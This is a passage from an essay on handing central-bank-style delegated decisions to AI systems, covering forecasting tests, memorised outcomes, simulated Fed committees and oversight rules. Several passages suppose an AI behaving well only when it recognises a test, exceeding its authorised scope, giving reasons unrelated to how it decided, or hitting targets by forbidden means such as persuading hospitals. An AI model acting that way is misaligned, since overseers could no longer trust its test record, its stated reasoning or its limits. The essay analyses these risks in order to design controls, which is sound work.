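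The model Kimi-K2 answered the first prompt with 5.0%, the Fed's actual rate on that day in 2006. Its explanation relied entirely on how the Fed had behaved in the 1990s. The match could be luck, but readers can't tell from the explanation. The test is also imperfect, because a sensible forecaster whose knowledge ended in 2002 might trust that knowledge less in a distant year than in 2005. Eliseev and Seleznev claim only that failing the test casts serious doubt on accuracy scores for past periods.

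Arunkumar and colleagues measured memory more directly. They gave models only a date and asked whether American growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. The score is the chance that a model ranks a strong quarter above a weak one, so blind guessing should give 0.5. They compared these models with others trained only on text from before the period in question. Growth was stronger in some eras than in others, so some of the comparison models scored up to 0.64 although they could not have known the answers. The main comparison model scored 0.48. Six of seven modern models scored significantly higher than that on the same questions, so they probably remembered which years had been good.

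It is less clear whether memory improves forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues had models read Fed documents, then used those readings in forecasts for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. For growth, the models that could remember changed the typical error by only a few per cent, and whether they helped depended on leaving out 2020 or 2021. The smallest difference the test could reliably detect was about 9% to 13%, so it could not settle whether memory helps. The readings also added nothing reliable to professional forecasts. The modern models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may remember more.

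Only forecasts made before the outcome avoid the problem entirely. A central bank's published record consists of such forecasts, but most of the evidence for AI does not. A two-year inflation forecast also takes two years to score, and by then the model that made it will be long out of date. Eliseev and Seleznev note that a model more than two months old rarely appears among the top ten in a popular ranking. We can still learn something about the developer's methods from the old model's record, but its successor may behave differently.

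Open forecasting tournaments give faster results. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that an AI system built by the British company Mantic had finished eighth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a public contest to forecast coming events. The system could not have memorized the outcomes, because the events had not yet happened. But the questions covered a single summer, so the result is only weak evidence of how well such a system would forecast inflation two years ahead. Central banks themselves do no better than simple equations at that range.

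### Artificial rate-setting committees

Other researchers try to predict what the Fed will do. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a committee from copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and gave each copy its own role. One works out what financial markets expect, and another drafts three policy options. Three "members", modelled on types of past Fed officials, debate the options and vote. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a similar design in which members differ in how they weigh inflation against jobs.

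Hou and colleagues simulated all 16 scheduled Fed meetings of 2023 and 2024, five times each. Their best version predicted 15 of the 16 decisions (93.75%), compared with 14 (87.5%) for the basic one. In its one miss, the best version got the direction right but was off by a quarter of a percentage point. Predicting no change every time would have been right nine times.

The system also had a lot of help from futures prices. Two days before each meeting, it received the probabilities they implied, which by then usually point clearly to the result. The fairest comparison would be with a forecaster who always picks the outcome with the highest implied probability, but the main comparisons leave this out. The model's training data may also have helped. OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's original knowledge cutoff, so the data could have covered the first six meetings, which include all four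 rate rises. Hou and colleagues say that their agents reason from current data instead of recalling events, but they did not test this as Eliseev and Seleznev did.

Even a perfect score would not show that the system sets interest rates well. It would have learned to copy the committee, so in 2021 it would have waited as long as the committee did to raise rates.

An experiment by Stevanović is more informative about how such a system might make policy. He asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast American inflation in 2021 while playing an experienced economist, a young one or a neutral one. The experienced character forecast higher inflation at first, and the gap narrowed as more data arrived. Both models' training data may have included the outcome, but Stevanović assumes that this raised every character's forecast equally and so didn't affect the gap. That assumption may not hold, because some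 well-known older economists warned of inflation in 2021, and training on accounts of their warnings might have raised the experienced character's forecast more than the others'.

Whatever caused the gap, a few words of instruction changed the forecast. If a central bank relied on such a system, whoever wrote its instructions would have some of the influence that governments now exercise through appointments. The public would need to see the instructions and every change to them.

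### What an AI delegate could match, exceed or lack

None of these writers compares an AI system with a central bank as a holder of delegated power, so the comparison below is inference except where it cites a source.

A government could give an AI system the same narrow goal as a central bank, and perhaps state it more exactly. When a government appoints Rogoff's conservative banker, it can only guess whether the person has the right temperament. With an AI system, it could try to specify the weight on output directly. But developers can't yet be sure that training has produced the preferences they intended. A system that took the 2% target too literally would ignore output, like the zealot in the opening section's example.

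Tucker also wants legislators to understand what they delegate well enough to question the delegate. He thinks they can explain an inflation target to voters, but probably not the technical quantities in an interest-rate formula. They could explain an AI system's target just as well, but questioning the system would be harder. A model can give plausible reasons that may have little to do with how it reached its answer, as Kimi-K2's account of its forecast shows. Judging a delegate by its stated reasoning is already difficult with a committee, and it would be riskier with an AI system.

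Central banks have few instruments, and outsiders can see when they use them. An AI system could be just as limited and easy to observe if engineers let it submit one number and do nothing else. With a general-purpose system that can write software, send messages and spend money, outsiders would have to check everything it did, including actions nobody had thought to forbid.

An AI delegate could be much better than a committee at publishing forecasts. Nine people struggle to agree on one projection, but a system could publish a forecast for every combination of energy prices and wage responses. An evaluator could also reword a question, as Arunkumar and colleagues did, and discard answers that contradict each other. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model that made a forecast, the evaluator can rerun it with the true gas price to see how much of the error came from the gas assumption.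 This would take many runs because the model's answers vary. A hundred forecasts of the same inflation figure are still tested against only one outcome, so publishing more often would add less than it might seem.

The greatest potential advantage of AI systems over central banks is that they can be tested on many more decisions. A rate-setting committee that meets eight times a year makes 80 decisions in a decade, while an AI system could make 30,000 simulated decisions in a short time. If a system passes N independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. This upper bound is about 4% for 80 decisions and 0.01% for 30,000.

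The second figure holds only if the system behaves in tests as it would in office. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes told testers it suspected a test. Suppose a system recognises 99% of the simulations and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 300 tests are then evidence of how it would behave in office, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. If it recognises every simulation, the tests provide no such evidence. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but they can't easily find out how many the system failed to recognise. Simulations also can't show how a real economy will respond two years later, so on that question we would have to wait as long to judge an AI system as to judge a committee.

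Rival forecasters are useful only if they make different mistakes. If n forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

If nine forecasters each have a typical error of 1.3 percentage points, about the size of the Fed staff's errors, and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 0.43 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.97, the figure is 1.28 points, and averaging a thousand such forecasts would barely reduce it. Human experts already have this problem. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank of England's errors and those of private forecasters. AI could make it worse, because copies of one model share all its blind spots, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If private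 forecasters came to rely on the same few models, their forecasts would also be much less useful as a benchmark.

Central banks replace their members one at a time, so policy rarely changes overnight. AI systems are technically easy to replace, and a new model could take the place of every "member" at once. Tucker's principles for central banks include committees in which each person has one vote, and nine copies of one model would not satisfy the purpose of that rule. A government could instead use systems from several developers and renew them in turn. It would still depend on a handful of companies, and some of the delegated power would pass to them because their staff can change a model's behaviour without a vote in parliament.

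People should be able to correct any AI system, but when the system sets monetary policy, unlike most software, the power to override it can defeat the purpose of delegating. If a minister could change the weight the system puts on output before an election, the public would expect the minister to do so, and the inflation bias would return.

One option is to separate the power to stop the system from the power to redirect it. A designated official could switch it off at any time, and control would pass to a human committee that is also independent of the minister. Changing its goal would require a public vote in the legislature. This works for interest rates because a committee has weeks to act. A system that made thousands of decisions an hour could do serious damage before anyone switched it off, so it would also need automatic limits.

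### Skill is not restraint

Forecasting tests measure what van 't Klooster calls technical competency, but not moral competency. An AI system could predict inflation perfectly and still pursue something other than its mandate, and good forecasts would help it do so more effectively. While it only advises, it also has little opportunity to misuse power, so a clean record in that role is limited evidence of how it would act as a decision-maker.

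The same is true of people, though Tucker thinks officials keep to their mandate because they want esteem. Nobody knows whether anything similar would restrain an AI system. It has no career to advance and no future job at a bank, which removes some familiar temptations, but it also has no reputation to lose in the way a governor does. Its restraint would have to come from training and outside controls.

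A highly capable AI model may also fail to stay within its authority. A company might find in internal tests that its most capable model does not reliably keep to its authorised scope, and cancel the release. The tests would have caught the fault in time, but the same company would have built the model, run the tests and decided how to respond. If the model were to hold public authority, this would be like letting a central bank decide whether it had kept to its mandate.

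Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the company aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. It treats giving AI irrevocable power over important matters as a much larger step, which the company wants to avoid for now. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the model and its user agree for each task on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The permission must expire unless someone renews it.

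Both documents, like Blinder, say it should be possible to take authority back. Anthropic's describes a general direction for change, while OpenAI's gives more definite limits for a single task. Neither sets a measurable standard for when a system has earned more freedom, or gives that decision to an outside body. Central bank law is clearer, because however well a central bank performs, it gains new powers only if the legislature grants them.

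### A worked example

An invented example applies these lessons to a task much narrower than monetary policy. A national blood service must decide each day how many units of platelets to prepare. Platelets keep for about a week, so if the service prepares too many, it throws some away. If it prepares too few, hospitals postpone operations. Managers fear blame for a postponed operation more than for waste, so they prepare more than the health minister would like. An AI system that only advised the managers might not correct this, which gives the service a reason to let the system make the decision.

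The minister sets the target after a debate in parliament. Hospitals may go short on no more than 2% of days, and the service may discard no more than 10% of its units. The target needs both limits because a system that only had to prevent shortages could always prepare the maximum. The system may submit one number a day, within a fixed range. It can't contact hospitals, change their orders or decide which hospital goes short.

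Every evening, the system publishes a forecast of demand for each of the next seven days, with a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The national statistics office scores these forecasts against the hospitals' records and compares them with a simple benchmark, the average for the same weekday over the past month. These forecasts are easier to judge than a central bank's because the number of platelets the service prepares hardly affects how many patients need them, so acting on a correct forecast doesn't make it look wrong.

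The minister also publishes a revocation rule in advance. If hospitals go short on six or more of the 90 days in any quarter, staff take back the decision. The table shows how this rule would apply to three systems, assuming that shortages on different days are independent.

| How often hospitals really go short under the system | Chance of losing authority in one quarter | Chance within a year |
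|---|---|---|
| 1% of days | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 2% of days, exactly on target | 1% | 4% |
| 8% of days | 74% | 99.5% |

The rule almost never rejects a good system and nearly always catches a bad one within a year. The comparable rule for central bankers, dismissal after three consecutive years of inflation above 3%, caught a lax one less than half the time. The platelet rule does better mainly because each day gives a new result. However, assuming that each day's result is independent makes the rule look more reliable than it is. A heatwave that keeps donors at home could cause six shortages in a row under any system, so the statistics office should also check whether the simple benchmark would have failed on the same days.

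Scoring results in this way tests only the system's skill. A system could keep shortages low by forbidden means, such as persuading hospitals to order less. The minister therefore needs a second rule that removes the system's authority at once if it takes any action beyond submitting its daily number, however good its results. The blood service must keep the logs used to check this, and the developer must not be able to edit them.

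The head of the service can override the number on any day but must publish the reason. Staff also set the number themselves on a few extra days each quarter, so that they don't forget how to plan production and can still use the override. Those days don't count towards the score. The system's authority expires after a year unless the minister renews it, and a new version of the model must start again as an adviser.

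Suppose the system does well for three years, and the service proposes that it also decide which hospitals go short when supplies run out. Its record would show that it can forecast platelet demand and has stayed within one narrow task. But the new task requires choosing between patients, so it fails Tucker's condition about deciding who gains and who loses, however accurate the forecasts are.
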